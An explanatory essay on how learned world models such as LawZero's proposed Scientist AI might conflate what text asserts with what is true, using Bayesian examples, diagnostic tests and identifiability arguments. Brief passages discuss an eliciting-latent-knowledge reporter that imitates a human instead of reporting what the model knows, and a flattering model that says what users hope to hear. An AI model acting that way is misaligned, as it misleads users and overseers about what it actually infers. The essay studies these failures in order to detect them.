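# How learned world models can mistake what text asserts for what is true

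## Statements, facts and the network that infers one from the other

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next word of a text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of books, articles, web pages and forum posts, nearly all written by people. Much of what these texts say is true, but some is mistaken or invented, and there is seldom a reliable sign of which is which. To answer questions about the world, rather than about what people tend to write, a model has to infer facts from these statements.

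Historians and juries infer facts from what people say. Probability theory has a standard account of how to do this well, and machine learning has a fast approximation, in which a neural network learns to go directly from the evidence to the answer. This approximation could fail if the network learns to treat "someone said x" as if it meant "x".

### One claim and one speaker

A claim is a statement about the world that is either true or false. Let x be the claim that the lake beside a certain village froze over in January 1880. The truth variable, T, is 1 if the lake froze and 0 if it did not. No living person saw the lake that month, but a surviving diary has an entry saying that it froze. The assertion variable, A, is 1 if the diary contains that entry and 0 if it does not. Anyone can determine A by reading the diary, but that doesn't settle T. T is therefore a latent variable, a quantity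 that a model uses to explain its data but never observes.

A statement can be false even though it is a fact that someone made it. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues give the example of Ptolemy in *The Scientist AI*, a plain-language overview from LawZero, a Montreal non-profit created by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The Sun does not revolve around the Earth, but it is true that Ptolemy wrote that it does.

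When the lake freezes, the diarist sees the ice, believes that the lake has frozen, and writes it down. The arrows run from fact to belief to statement and never backwards, since writing an entry does not freeze a lake. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, rely on this direction: states of the world generally cause human beliefs, which in turn affect what people say. They also treat beliefs and intentions as unobservable, so the diarist's belief is a latent variable too. Either step can go wrong. She might have heard about the ice from a neighbour who was mistaken, or have written the entry to impress a cousin without believing it.

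A world model is a probability model of how facts arise and how they lead people to say things. For the lake it needs very little. Suppose the lake freezes in one January out of five. That 0.2 is the prior, the probability of the latent variable before anyone looks at the data. Suppose too that the diarist comes to believe in a freeze with probability 0.8 if there was one and 0.04 if there was not, that she writes down three-quarters of what she believes, and that she never writes what she does not believe. Multiplying along the arrows, the entry appears with probability 0.6 if the lake froze and 0.03 if it did not. The posterior is the probability of the latent variable after the data have been taken into account, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

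P(T=1 | A=1) = P(A=1 | T=1) P(T=1) / [ P(A=1 | T=1) P(T=1) + P(A=1 | T=0) P(T=0) ]

With these numbers it comes to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.024), or about 0.83.

If the diarist were instead a teller of tall tales, he might write of a freeze with probability 0.6 if it happened and 0.5 if it did not. The entry would be identical and A would still be 1, but the posterior would be 0.12 / 0.52, or about 0.23, barely above the prior. The strength of a statement as evidence depends on how much more likely the source is to make it when it is true than when it is false. That ratio is 20 for the diarist and 1.2 for the teller of tall tales. A rule that copied A into T would give the same answer for both.

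### Many claims at once

A learner isn't given these numbers for every author on the internet, so it has to work out from the text which sources are reliable on which subjects, and which claims bear on which others. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, therefore treat the world model as uncertain too. Their learner would keep many candidate theories of how the data came about and weight each one by its prior times the probability it gives to the data. The prior halves with each extra bit needed to write a theory down, so shorter theories start with more weight.

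Even with the theory fixed, the calculation quickly becomes too large as the number of claims grows. If the lake froze, the ferry probably stopped, the ice merchant probably had a good spring, and the parish register may record a drowning. Each of these claims has its own truth variable and its own witnesses. Finding the posterior for one claim with Bayes' rule requires summing over every combination of truth values for the others. Thirty yes/no claims have over a billion combinations. Three hundred have about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Shortcuts exist when the links between claims form a simple tree, but the links between claims in a library do not.

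Bengio and colleagues illustrate the problem with wet grass. It is easy to say how probable wet grass is, given rain. The probability of rain, given wet grass, is harder because it depends on snow, sleet, sprinklers and every other way grass can get wet, including causes not mentioned in the question. They also point to Go, whose rules fit on a page of code although nobody can compute perfect play. A world model may be short and still require an infeasible amount of computation to answer questions.

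One remedy is to sample the combinations with Markov chain Monte Carlo methods, which move among them at random and visit each roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. The fraction of visits in which the lake froze then estimates the posterior for T. These methods can be very slow. They can also stay near one good explanation of the data for a very long time before reaching another that is just as good. They usually have to be run again for each new question.

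### A trained guess in place of the sum

Amortized inference does most of its computation in advance. *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017), a review, explains the term as the use of past inferences to support future ones. The word comes from accounting, where a firm amortizes a large expense by spreading it over many years. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (2018) credits its use in inference to Gershman and Goodman in 2014 and traces the technique to Dayan and colleagues in 1995. Older methods adjust a new set of numbers for each piece of data until they describe its posterior. Amortized inference instead trains a neural network, called the inference network, whose single set of weights can turn any piece of data into an approximate posterior in one pass.

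An existing world model provides a simple way to train an inference network. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) describes the method for models of human cognition. One draws the latent variables from the prior, runs the model forwards to simulate data, and trains the network to recover the latent variables from the data alone.

In the lake example, a computer would simulate a thousand Januaries. The lake freezes in about 200 of them, and 120 of those produce a diary entry. It stays open in the other 800, and 24 of those produce an entry. The network receives only the diary and outputs a probability that the lake froze. The training program scores that output against the true value of T, which the simulation recorded. The usual score is the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. Over the 144 winters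 with an entry, an output of 120/144, or 0.83, gives the best average score, which is the same figure as Bayes' rule gave. The network never computes the sum in the rule's denominator, because the 144 winters already include both the frozen and the open cases.

When the data include no known values of T, the world model and the inference network need a different training method. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) describes the standard one, the variational autoencoder, which trains both together on observed data by maximising a single objective. The latent variable is never labelled, so it gets its meaning only from how it helps explain the data.

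According to the same tutorial, amortized inference is fast, and its output should be close to the true posterior if the network is expressive enough and well trained. These conditions matter because the network uses one set of weights for every question, so a rule that is roughly right in common cases and badly wrong in rare ones may add little to the average loss. If most speakers resemble the diarist, a network that gives a high probability whenever a source has asserted the claim will score fairly well. To do better, it has to account for who is speaking, what they had to gain, and what other sources say about the ferry.

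The method works well on problems of modest size. Ko and Domke (2026), in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, built a single network that handles statistical models with differing priors, numbers of latent variables and numbers of observations. On their benchmarks, its approximations were competitive with those of NUTS, a widely used Monte Carlo sampler, and took much less computation per question. Most earlier networks, they note, served one model or a narrow family of models. These problems are still far smaller than a web of claims as large as human writing. Bengio and colleagues similarly acknowledged in 2025 that the methods they favour had been tried only on theories from particular domains, short enough for a small network to write out. Nobody has yet built the design at full scale, so evidence on the failure at issue has to come from theory and from smaller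 or different systems.

### What next-word training leaves out

Language models are usually trained without any check on T. The training program takes a passage, has the model assign probabilities to the next word, and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the word that came next. If we treat the whole diary entry as one word for simplicity, the best possible forecast without other information is that the entry will appear with probability 0.144, the sum of 0.12 and 0.024. A model with an internal account of lakes, cold spells and honest diarists gives this forecast, and so does a model that has merely counted how often such entries occur. The two get identical scores on this entry because the score depends on A and not on T.

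Some grasp of the facts helps a model predict richer text. A model that has in effect worked out that the lake froze can also predict the ferry log and the ice merchant's letters, so next-word training may well lead a model to encode something like T internally. But the training objective doesn't tie that internal quantity to any output. Asked whether the lake froze, the model produces what such a text would probably say next. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts language models, which initially learn which words follow a snippet of text, with the predictor LawZero wants, which would learn how probable it is that a statement is true.

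Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". Models trained on it would assert that the Earth is flat unless developers corrected them afterwards, and every further copy of the sentence would make the correction harder. Someone weighing testimony would treat the thousandth copy from the same few enthusiasts mostly as evidence about what those enthusiasts believe. Bengio and colleagues point out that instructions in the prompt are a weak remedy. A model trained on human text has also learned how people respond when asked to make only true statements, and they sometimes still lie or get things wrong.

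### Where the question comes from

This worry predates the proposal that gave it its present form. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider a model that predicts what a set of cameras will show. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that the pictures look fine while the scene in front of them is a disaster. The model's internal workings might reflect the tampering even though its predicted pictures do not. The camera picture corresponds to A, and the scene corresponds to T.

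One natural idea is to train a second network, a reporter, to answer questions about the scene from the first model's internal state. A reporter can do well in training either by translating that state faithfully or by working out what a person looking at the pictures would conclude. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of proposed solutions, discuss cases in which the wrong strategy, imitating the person, is much simpler and faster than translating.

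Bengio's group extended the problem from cameras to text with the Scientist AI, a proposed system meant to estimate how probable statements are without imitating the people who make them. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested that the system treat the truth of X as one latent cause of the observed event "someone wrote X", alongside others such as the author's intentions. Their 2026 formal version starts from a huge set of yes/no variables, each named by a sentence. Most text enters the data as a communication act, a record that source S said X at a certain time and place. The truth of X is a latent variable whose posterior probability a neural network must estimate. For example, a flat-Earth society's claim that the Earth accelerates constantly upwards is entered as a true record of what the society said. The claim itself should end up with a negligible posterior probability because it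 fits so badly with everything else.

Naming a variable "x is true" does not by itself tie its value to x. At *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the programme, an audience member asked Bengio which part of the plan was likely to be hardest. He answered that the latent variables might come to mean something else, and said he had arguments that this should not happen but could not completely rule it out. The 2026 paper likewise presents the separation between truth and testimony as a premise for experiments to check. The inference network receives the record of what people said as input, and for most ordinary claims that record agrees with the facts, so the network might answer about T by reading off A.

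## Three ways the two variables can become one

Truth-assertion collapse is any outcome in which the variable labelled as truth, T, carries no information about the world beyond what people say, or none. The model may read T directly off A, the variable for what a text asserts, or T may come to represent majority opinion or nothing at all. These failures produce different wrong answers but also give right answers on many questions, so telling them apart requires exact definitions and several test questions.

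### A rumour about a dam

Let x be the claim that the dam above a town has cracked. Dams seldom crack, so the prior is 0.01. If the dam has cracked, any given townsperson will state x with probability 0.9. If it has not, he will still state x with probability 0.3, because the dam groans in cold weather and some people mistake the noise for a crack. One townsperson now states x. The probability that he states x and the dam has cracked is 0.009, and the probability that he states x and the dam is sound is 0.297. The posterior is therefore 0.009/0.306, or about 0.029.

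The odds that the claim was true started at 1 to 99, and the statement multiplied them by three. A listener should think a crack more likely than not only if a speaker is more than 99 times as likely to state x when it is true as when it is false.

The example assumes that townspeople form their views separately. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* makes the same assumption in its model of testimony, where a source's report depends on the item it covers, not on other sources' reports.

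### The three solutions

Let q be the probability the inference network assigns to T = 1, and let D be its full record: who spoke, what they stood to gain, what others said, and any measurements. A sound network keeps q close to P(T=1 | D).

In the copying solution, q is close to 1 whenever A = 1, whatever else D contains, so it is close to 1 for the dam. The world model can cause this even if the inference network is perfect. Suppose that in the learned world model, people always state x when T = 1 and never when T = 0, and the prior probability that T = 1 is 0.306. This model predicts that a townsperson will state the rumour with probability 0.306, exactly as the correct model does. But once a townsperson states it, Bayes' rule gives a posterior probability of 1 that T = 1, which the inference network then outputs.

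Such a model would be correct for some speakers. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, asked 100 participants to watch a player hunt for keys in a puzzle and rate sentences such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1". The player knew where every key was, so the probability that the player believed a key was in a box equaled the probability that it was there. If the player also announced every belief and said nothing else, statements and facts would match too, and the copying solution treats townspeople as if they were that player.

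The consensus solution replaces T with another variable, M, which is 1 if most people believe x or would state it. The network's q is then close to P(M=1 | D). In a large town, about 90 per cent of people would state the rumour if the dam had cracked and about 30 per cent if it had not. A majority would state it only if it were true, so M and T always agree and the consensus solution gives 0.029, the right answer. If the rumour were more tempting, and 60 per cent of people would state it even with a sound dam, a majority would state it whether or not it were true. The consensus solution would then give nearly 1, while Bayes' rule gives 0.015. The consensus solution is similar to the human simulator discussed in work on eliciting latent knowledge, which answers as a particular person would.

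If the model doesn't use the latent, q stays at the prior for every D. It gives 0.01 for the dam, which is not far from 0.029, and it will often be nearly right when the evidence is weak. But it would still give 0.01 with strong evidence, such as an engineer's photographs from the dam.

### The right variable and the wrong question

A network can infer T correctly and err only in the last step, by answering a question about what people would say. Suppose it correctly infers a probability of 0.029 that the dam has cracked, but takes "has the dam cracked?" to mean "would the next townsperson say that it has?" Its answer is then 0.029 × 0.9 + 0.971 × 0.3, or about 0.32.

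Bengio and colleagues recognise this danger as a collapse in which factual syntax, the notation for claims about the world, comes to mean only that someone communicated the claim. They require a predictor to have "semantic coverage", which means it must not confidently exclude the intended reading of a claim unless the data deductively warrant it. When the reading is uncertain, the predictor's probabilities should reflect that.

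The misreading is hard to classify as dishonesty. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call an answer truthful if it matches the variable's actual value, and honest if it gives the value that is most probable under the system's own world model. By these definitions, a system whose world model has merged T with A is honest when it reports that the dam has cracked, even though the report is probably untrue. Their framework does not cover the misread question, because it assumes that a question refers unambiguously to a variable in a language that the system and its developers share.

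### Asserting, believing and being true

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore discussed sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Both halves can be true together, since plenty of rain falls without a given person knowing about it, yet nobody can sensibly assert the whole. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, follow the usual explanation, which is that asserting something presents the speaker as believing it. If a pupil called Robin reads "It is raining" aloud from a worksheet and adds that she doesn't believe it, the oddness disappears, because she has said the words without vouching for them. Their analysis accordingly records the state of the world, the speaker's evidence, her belief and her speech act separately. (The language models they tested recognised the oddness, but apparently by recalling a rule about such sentences and not by reasoning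 about the speaker.)

Moore's sentence is ordinary in the third person. For example, in 1400 the Earth went round the Sun and hardly anyone believed it. A consensus solution has to give that combination probability zero, because its truth variable is whatever most people believe. A copying solution likewise gives probability zero to a claim being true when the speaker didn't make it. In the correct model of the rumour, the probability that the dam has cracked and a given townsperson doesn't mention it is 0.001 rather than zero.

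A statement can also be good evidence when the speaker doesn't believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes Lackey's case of a creationist teacher called Stella. She has read the textbooks on evolution and tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, though she does not believe it. Lackey argues that the children can still come to know it from her. Unlike the diarist at the frozen lake, who wrote down what she believed, Stella makes a statement that is connected to the facts through the textbooks rather than through her beliefs. A model that weighed statements only by their sincerity would wrongly discount hers.

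### What can look like collapse

A high value of P(T=1 | A=1) is often correct. If a friend who reliably reports sports results tells you that your team won last night, you should believe it, but it is less clear whether you should believe a stranger who says the same thing. Suppose a dam's engineer reports a crack with probability 0.9 if there is one and 0.001 if there is not. If the prior probability of a crack is 0.01, her report raises it to 0.90. The copying solution gives nearly the same figure, so it cannot be detected from one answer about one reliable source.

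In Lackey's example of compulsive trust, Quinn is so infatuated with Kevin that he believes whatever Kevin says. Kevin says, truthfully and on excellent evidence, that he is moving to Brooklyn, and Quinn believes it. Quinn's belief is true and comes from a good source, but he would have held it just as firmly despite massive evidence that Kevin was lying. Some philosophers hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable. Others allow trust by default, but even they don't allow it when the hearer has good reason to doubt. So trusting a stranger's directions to a hotel is not copying, as long as the hearer would stop trusting them if given a reason for doubt.

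An ignorant network can look like one with an unused latent because both answer with the prior. If the townspeople were just as likely to state the rumour whether the dam was sound or cracked, their statements would carry no information, and the prior would be the right answer. The engineer's report would change the ignorant network's answer but not the answer of a network with an unused latent.

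Hallucination is different again, because the language model fluently invents something its record doesn't mention. For example, it might make up an inspection report on the dam, complete with a date and an inspector's name. The copying solution errs by following the record too closely, so any falsehood it repeats is one that somebody stated.

A flattering system says something different from what it has inferred. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) uses short scenes in which a baker asks an expert how a cake tasted. Each scene gives the expert's real opinion, from one to five stars, and the model chooses what she would probably say. She might describe a two-star cake more kindly than she rated it. One can test a system for flattery by keeping its record fixed and changing what the user hopes to hear. The user should not state a view on the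 claim during the test, because a copying system would treat that view as another assertion and follow it.

Lie detection may miss collapse altogether. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tests ways to detect when a model states something it believes to be false. The paper acknowledges that it is difficult to say in general whether a model believes something, and sets working criteria. One is that the model has predicted its training text well when it could not have done so without internalising the claim as true. If a collapsed model repeats a popular error, it may hold no contrary belief for a detector to find.

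### Four tests

Each test changes one feature of the dam rumour and leaves the claim alone.

The simplest change is to the source. When the engineer states x instead of a townsperson, the answer should go from 0.029 to 0.90. Friedl and colleagues describe the same kind of change in the opposite direction, in which a system that reports the weather from instrument readings learns that the wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". A capable system then relies on its prior for wind or on the other instruments' readings, while a copying system keeps reporting no wind.

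A second change gives the townsperson a motive. Suppose a developer who wants cheap land pays him to say that the dam has cracked, and he would take the money whatever the dam's condition. He is now equally likely to state x whether or not x is true, so the answer should be 0.01. Psychologists call a listener's attention to a speaker's reliability and motives epistemic vigilance. People generally have some of it. *Under the Influence* (2026) reviews research in which people found scientific work less credible after learning that it was privately funded.

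Now suppose two townspeople contradict each other, and each would deny the rumour with probability 0.1 if the dam had cracked and 0.3 if it had not. A denial then divides the odds by three, which cancels the other speaker's statement, so the probability that the dam cracked should return to 0.01. A copying system instead assigns a probability near 1 to both the claim and its denial. Bengio and colleagues note that two contradictory claims can both be asserted but cannot both be true.

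Disagreement should also change how far a listener trusts each witness. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensic work, gives an example in which witnesses report the colour of a ball and any of them may lie. When a second witness agrees with the first that it was white, the probability that the first told the truth rises from 85 to 95 per cent. A third witness then reports black. Confidence in each of the first two drops to 83 per cent, and confidence in the third is 76 per cent, although all three were equally likely to lie at the start.

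The last test uses a false claim that nearly everyone believes. Suppose 90 per cent of the town would say that the dam has cracked whether or not it has, and the prior of 0.01 already takes account of reassuring gauge readings. A townsperson's statement then adds no evidence, so the answer should stay at 0.01. The test is meaningful only if the record contains the evidence against the claim. Without that evidence, believing the claim could be an ordinary mistake, just as a careful reader of a medieval library might well have concluded that the Sun circles the Earth.

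| Change to the rumour | Correct answer | Copying solution | Consensus solution | Unused latent | Misread question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer states it | 0.90 | Fails: no change, near 1 | Passes: 0.90 | Fails: 0.01 | Nearly passes: 0.84 |
| The speaker takes money to state it | 0.01 | Fails: near 1 | Passes: 0.01 | Passes: 0.01 | Fails: 0.31 |
| Two speakers contradict each other | 0.01 | Fails: near 1 for both sides | Passes: 0.01 | Passes: 0.01 | Fails: 0.31 |
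| Nearly everyone states it regardless | 0.01 | Fails: near 1 | Fails: near 1 | Passes: 0.01 | Fails: 0.90 |

The unused latent passes three tests without using any evidence, because the right answer in those tests happens to be the prior. It fails only when the evidence is good. The consensus solution also passes three tests, because the majority would be right about the dam in the first three rows. A developer who tested a system only with unreliable speakers could miss the first failure, and one who tested it only on subjects where public opinion is sound could miss the second.

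To detect a misread question, Bengio and colleagues also suggest stating the same claim both as a fact and as something people say. "The dam has cracked" should get a probability of 0.029, and "the next townsperson will say that the dam has cracked" should get 0.32. If both get 0.32, the system is probably reading the first as the second. They also propose checking that answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation, and that they are consistent across claims that contradict or entail each other.

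### When all the evidence is testimony

Many claims have no direct measurement to check them against. *On Rational Jurisprudence* (2022) treats all courtroom evidence as testimony, because even a gun means little in a murder trial until somebody testifies about who owned it, whose fingerprints were on it and whether it matches the bullets. It also assumes that no act of testifying by itself entails guilt or innocence, so T and A remain logically distinct even when A is the only evidence.

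In such cases the correct posterior depends entirely on what people have said and may well agree with the majority, so agreement with the majority is not a sign of collapse. A tester can still check for collapse by varying how the statements came about. If five townspeople, asked separately, all state the rumour, the odds triple five times and the posterior is about 0.71. If four of them are only repeating what the first told them, and would have done so whatever the state of the dam, the odds triple only once and the posterior is still 0.029. A system that merely counts speakers gives the same answer for both groups.

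It is harder to say where the figures for reliability come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an old objection to the demand that hearers first establish that testimony is reliable. I may need Bill to confirm what Alice says, and Carly to confirm that Bill is truthful. This chain either comes back to Alice or never ends. One reply is that a listener can check some claims in person. If a friend often announces a new puppy, the listener can go and look, and a good record on puppies then supports trust in similar reports that nobody can check. It is less clear how far that record supports trust on very different subjects, since a person may be reliable about pets and unreliable about politics.

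Sometimes a reader has no earlier evidence about a source to carry over. In another of Lackey's cases, aliens drop a notebook, written in what looks like English, which seems to record that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no second witness, no track record for the writers and no idea whether they write diaries or fiction. Two careful reasoners with different prior views about how honest aliens are would reach different posteriors from the same page, and nothing on the page would show which of them was right.

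## Whether human statements alone can settle what is true

The finder of the alien notebook had a single page to go on, whereas a language model has billions, many of them about the same things. To test whether enough text could make a reader's starting views about honesty irrelevant, we can imagine a learner with unlimited text, which gives it the exact frequency of every combination of statements. If several incompatible accounts of the truth still fit those frequencies, more text of the same kind can't settle which account is right.

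Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if, given the model's assumptions, only one value fits the exact distribution of the observable data. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) treats identifiability as a precondition for estimation, since nobody can reliably estimate a quantity when many of its values fit the data equally well.

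### One logbook

A lighthouse keeper writes in his log each day whether there was fog on the water, and over the years 60 per cent of his entries record fog. For each day, T is 1 if there was fog and A is 1 if the log records it. There are three unknowns: the prior π, which is the share of days with fog; the probability a that he records fog when there is some; and the probability b that he records it when there is none. The log ties them together with one equation:

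π a + (1 − π) b = 0.6

A log with fog entries on 60 per cent of days fits many combinations of fog frequency and keeper accuracy. If there is fog on 60 per cent of days and the keeper never errs, a fog entry is always right. If there is fog on half of days, and the keeper records it with probability 0.8 when it is there and 0.4 when it isn't (0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6), a fog entry is right with probability 0.67. If there is fog on 40 per cent of days and those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.4 (0.36 + 0.24 = 0.6), a fog entry is right with probability 0.6. The keeper may also write "fog" on 60 per cent of days without looking up, and then an entry is no evidence of fog. A longer log would not narrow the choice, because all these cases produce fog entries at the same rate.

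### Three logbooks

Suppose the ferry captain and the postmistress also keep logs, and that all three err independently given T. On a foggy day, in other words, learning that the keeper missed the fog tells you nothing about whether the captain missed it. Three yes/no entries have eight combinations, whose probabilities sum to one, so the logs supply seven free numbers. The unknowns are the prior and two probabilities for each writer, which also makes seven. If for simplicity all three writers are equally good, the settings that one log could not separate now come apart:

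| Setting (prior; probability of a fog entry with fog, without fog) | A given log records fog | Two given logs both do | All three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6; 1, 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 |
| 0.5; 0.8, 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.288 |
| 0.4; 0.9, 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.330 |

Two logs would not be enough, because they supply only three numbers for five unknowns. A prior of 0.5 with probabilities of about 0.845 and 0.355 matches the bottom row exactly for one log and for two, but gives 0.324 instead of 0.330 in the last column. The third log therefore distinguishes the two sets of values, though doing so with any confidence would take several years of daily entries.

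Matching the number of equations to the number of unknowns proves nothing by itself. Allman and colleagues cite a model with three hidden classes and four yes/no observations. It has 14 unknowns and 15 free probabilities, and infinitely many settings still fit. For three logs and a yes/no truth there is a direct argument. Let d₁ = a₁ − b₁ for the keeper, and likewise d₂ and d₃ for the others. The covariance of two logs is the amount by which they record fog together more often than chance would produce. Because the errors are independent, it comes to

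c₁₂ = π(1 − π) d₁d₂

and similarly for the other pairs. Now take each log's deviation from its own average and multiply the three deviations together. The mean of that product is

t = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) d₁d₂d₃

The unknown d's cancel if one squares t and divides by the three covariances:

t² / (c₁₂ c₁₃ c₂₃) = (1 − 2π)² / (π(1 − π))

We can observe everything on the left side. In the bottom row of the table, each covariance is 0.06 and t is 0.006, so the left side is 1/6. The right side equals 1/6 only when the prior is 0.4 or 0.6. Once we pick one of these, the covariances, t and the averages determine the rest.

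The general result is a theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal, which Allman and colleagues build on. Suppose the hidden variable has r classes. For each of three sources, write a table with one row per class, giving the probability of each thing the source might say. The table's Kruskal rank is the largest number k such that every set of k rows is linearly independent. If the three ranks add up to at least 2r + 2, only one setting of the probabilities fits, apart from renaming the classes. A truth variable has two classes, so the sum must reach 6. A yes/no source has rank 2 if its probability of saying yes differs between true and false claims, and rank 1 if it doesn't. Three informative sources therefore just meet the condition, but if one source's answers don't depend on whether the claim is true, the sum falls to 5. Both classes must also occur, and the analyst has to know how many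 classes there are.

Swapping the two classes is harmless when a biologist sorts bacteria into unnamed strains, but here it exchanges true and false. Swapping them in the bottom row gives fog on 60 per cent of days and three writers who record it with probability 0.4 when it is there and 0.9 when it is not, yet the logs would be the same. To rule out the swapped version, one has to assume that at least one particular source states the claim more often when it is true than when it is false. One source is enough, because the signs of the covariances show which of the others tend to agree with it. The assumption is safe for fog, since a word that people used mainly on clear days wouldn't mean fog. It is less safe for rumours, because people may spread a lively false story further than a dull true one.

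Web text fails to meet these conditions in several ways. The argument requires the same sources to judge many comparable claims at steady error rates, but most authors write about a few subjects of their own choosing, and their silence on other subjects isn't a denial. The lack of independence is a more serious problem.

### When everyone hears the same bulletin

Suppose none of the three writers looks outside. Each listens to the morning radio bulletin and copies what it announced into the log, with the occasional slip. Let B be 1 if the bulletin announces fog. B is a shared belief, and the fog affects the logs only through it. The probability of any combination of entries is then

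P(A₁, A₂, A₃) = Σ P(B=b) P(A₁ | B=b) P(A₂ | B=b) P(A₃ | B=b), summed over b = 0 and 1

T does not appear. Kruskal's theorem applies with B in the place of T, so the logs reveal how often the bulletin announces fog and how faithfully each writer copies it. What they imply about the fog itself is only

P(B=1) = π g + (1 − π) h

where g and h are the probabilities that the bulletin announces fog when there is some and when there is none. This is the equation for a single logbook again. If P(B=1) is 0.6, the three settings that fitted the keeper's log all fit the bulletin, and a thousand more listeners with logbooks would change nothing.

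The logs do not determine how B and T are related. Let u be the probability of fog given an announcement and v the probability of fog without one, where u and v can be any numbers between 0 and 1 except both 0 or both 1. Setting π = 0.6u + 0.4v, g = 0.6u/π and h = 0.6(1 − u)/(1 − π) then reproduces the logs exactly. With u = 1 and v = 0, T is identical to B, which is the consensus solution. With u = v, T is independent of everything anyone wrote, which is the unused latent. The true account is one of the other choices. Each log entry has the same probability under all of these choices, so next-word training cannot favour the true one.

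A learner that treated the three logs as independent observations of the weather would be worse off than one that gave up. Its variable labelled "fog" would track the bulletin's report rather than the actual weather. Its model would still fit the logs perfectly, with sensible error rates for each writer, so no test of fit on the logs could expose the mistake.

Adding more sources does not solve the problem. The four combinations of T and B can be treated as four hidden classes. Allman and colleagues prove that five yes/no sources are enough to distinguish four classes, except at parameter settings that a random draw has zero probability of hitting. One exception they describe is when the sources behave identically in two classes, because the data then determine only the sum of those classes' shares. This happens in a town where everyone relies on one radio. If a few writers look out of the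 window, the classes differ slightly and the theorem applies again in principle. But it still would not show which of the four classes are the foggy ones, and the difference might be too small to detect in any real archive.

Two people who check the water independently of each other and of the radio would restore identifiability up to the swap, provided the learner can work out who relied on what. With the bulletin, they give three separate routes by which information about the fog reaches the text. One observer would not be enough, because two routes are no better than two logs. An anchor, such as a fog sensor's readings for a sample of days, would supply u and v directly. So the number of people who repeat a claim matters much less than the number of ways the fact could have reached them. For example, whether a ferry runs on Sundays reaches the web by many routes, while the course of a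 medieval battle may reach it through one chronicle.

An estimation method that assumes independent errors can do worse than a majority vote when sources share errors. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) tested 13 agents on exam-style multiple-choice questions. Six were variants of one weak model and scored between 43 and 49 per cent, while four were variants of a stronger model and scored between 76 and 83 per cent. A standard method of this kind agreed with the weak group's most common answer on 98.8 per cent of questions, though that answer was right only 47 per cent of the time. The method scored 50 per cent, while a simple majority vote scored 62 per cent, and it ranked the agents by reliability in nearly reverse order. The method beat the majority vote on simulated agents whose errors were independent.

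Counting each family of related agents as about one vote raised the score to about 72 per cent. Berti-Equille repeated this on 2,852 smaller pools of agents across four benchmarks. The correction tended to help when the largest group was weaker than the other agents and to hurt when it was the strongest. She tried to tell these situations apart with two statistics computed without the answer key, but with the benchmarks pooled, both did barely better than chance. Another statistic might work, but the bulletin example would lead us to expect this result, because a group that shares a right answer can show the same pattern of agreement as a group that shares a wrong one.

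### Asking people what others will say

People can report how sure they are as well as how they vote, but *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) shows that votes and confidence together are still not enough to settle what is true. Its examples are the questions of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it is not; Harrisburg is) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). In the paper's model of the Philadelphia question, everyone starts with a probability of 7/12 that the answer is yes. If it were yes, 20/21 of people would vote yes; if it is no, 2/3 would, because they remember a large historic city. In the Columbia model, the starting probability is 1/3, and 2/3 of people would vote yes if the answer is yes and 1/6 if it is no.

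Two-thirds of people therefore vote yes on both questions. In each case, Bayes' rule gives a yes voter a confidence of 2/3 and a no voter a confidence of 5/6. An analyst who sees only the votes and confidences cannot tell the two questions apart, even though their correct answers are opposite.

Their first theorem generalizes this. For any chosen answer, the proof constructs a prior probability under which that answer is correct and the data are unchanged. This prior is one over a sum across the groups of voters, where each term is a group's share of the vote divided by its confidence in the chosen answer. For "yes" the sum is (2/3)/(2/3) + (1/3)/(1/6) = 3, which gives the Columbia prior of 1/3. For "no" it is (2/3)/(1/3) + (1/3)/(5/6) = 2.4, which gives the Philadelphia prior of 5/12. The data don't show what people believed before they received their own evidence, so the prior can be chosen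 to make either answer correct.

Their remedy is to ask each person to predict how others will vote, and to choose the answer that turns out more popular than predicted. Respondents in the model know how votes would split in each possible world but not which world they are in, so each prediction lies between the two splits. For Philadelphia, the average prediction is 81 per cent yes but the actual share is 67, so the rule picks no. For Columbia, the actual share is higher than the average prediction of 42 per cent, so the rule picks yes. The rule works for two-answer questions because the correct answer always gets a larger share of votes in the world where it is correct than in the other. Since people's predictions mix the two worlds, they fall short of its actual vote. In tests on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3 per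 cent fewer errors than majority voting. It made 48 per cent fewer on state capitals and 14 per cent fewer on general knowledge.

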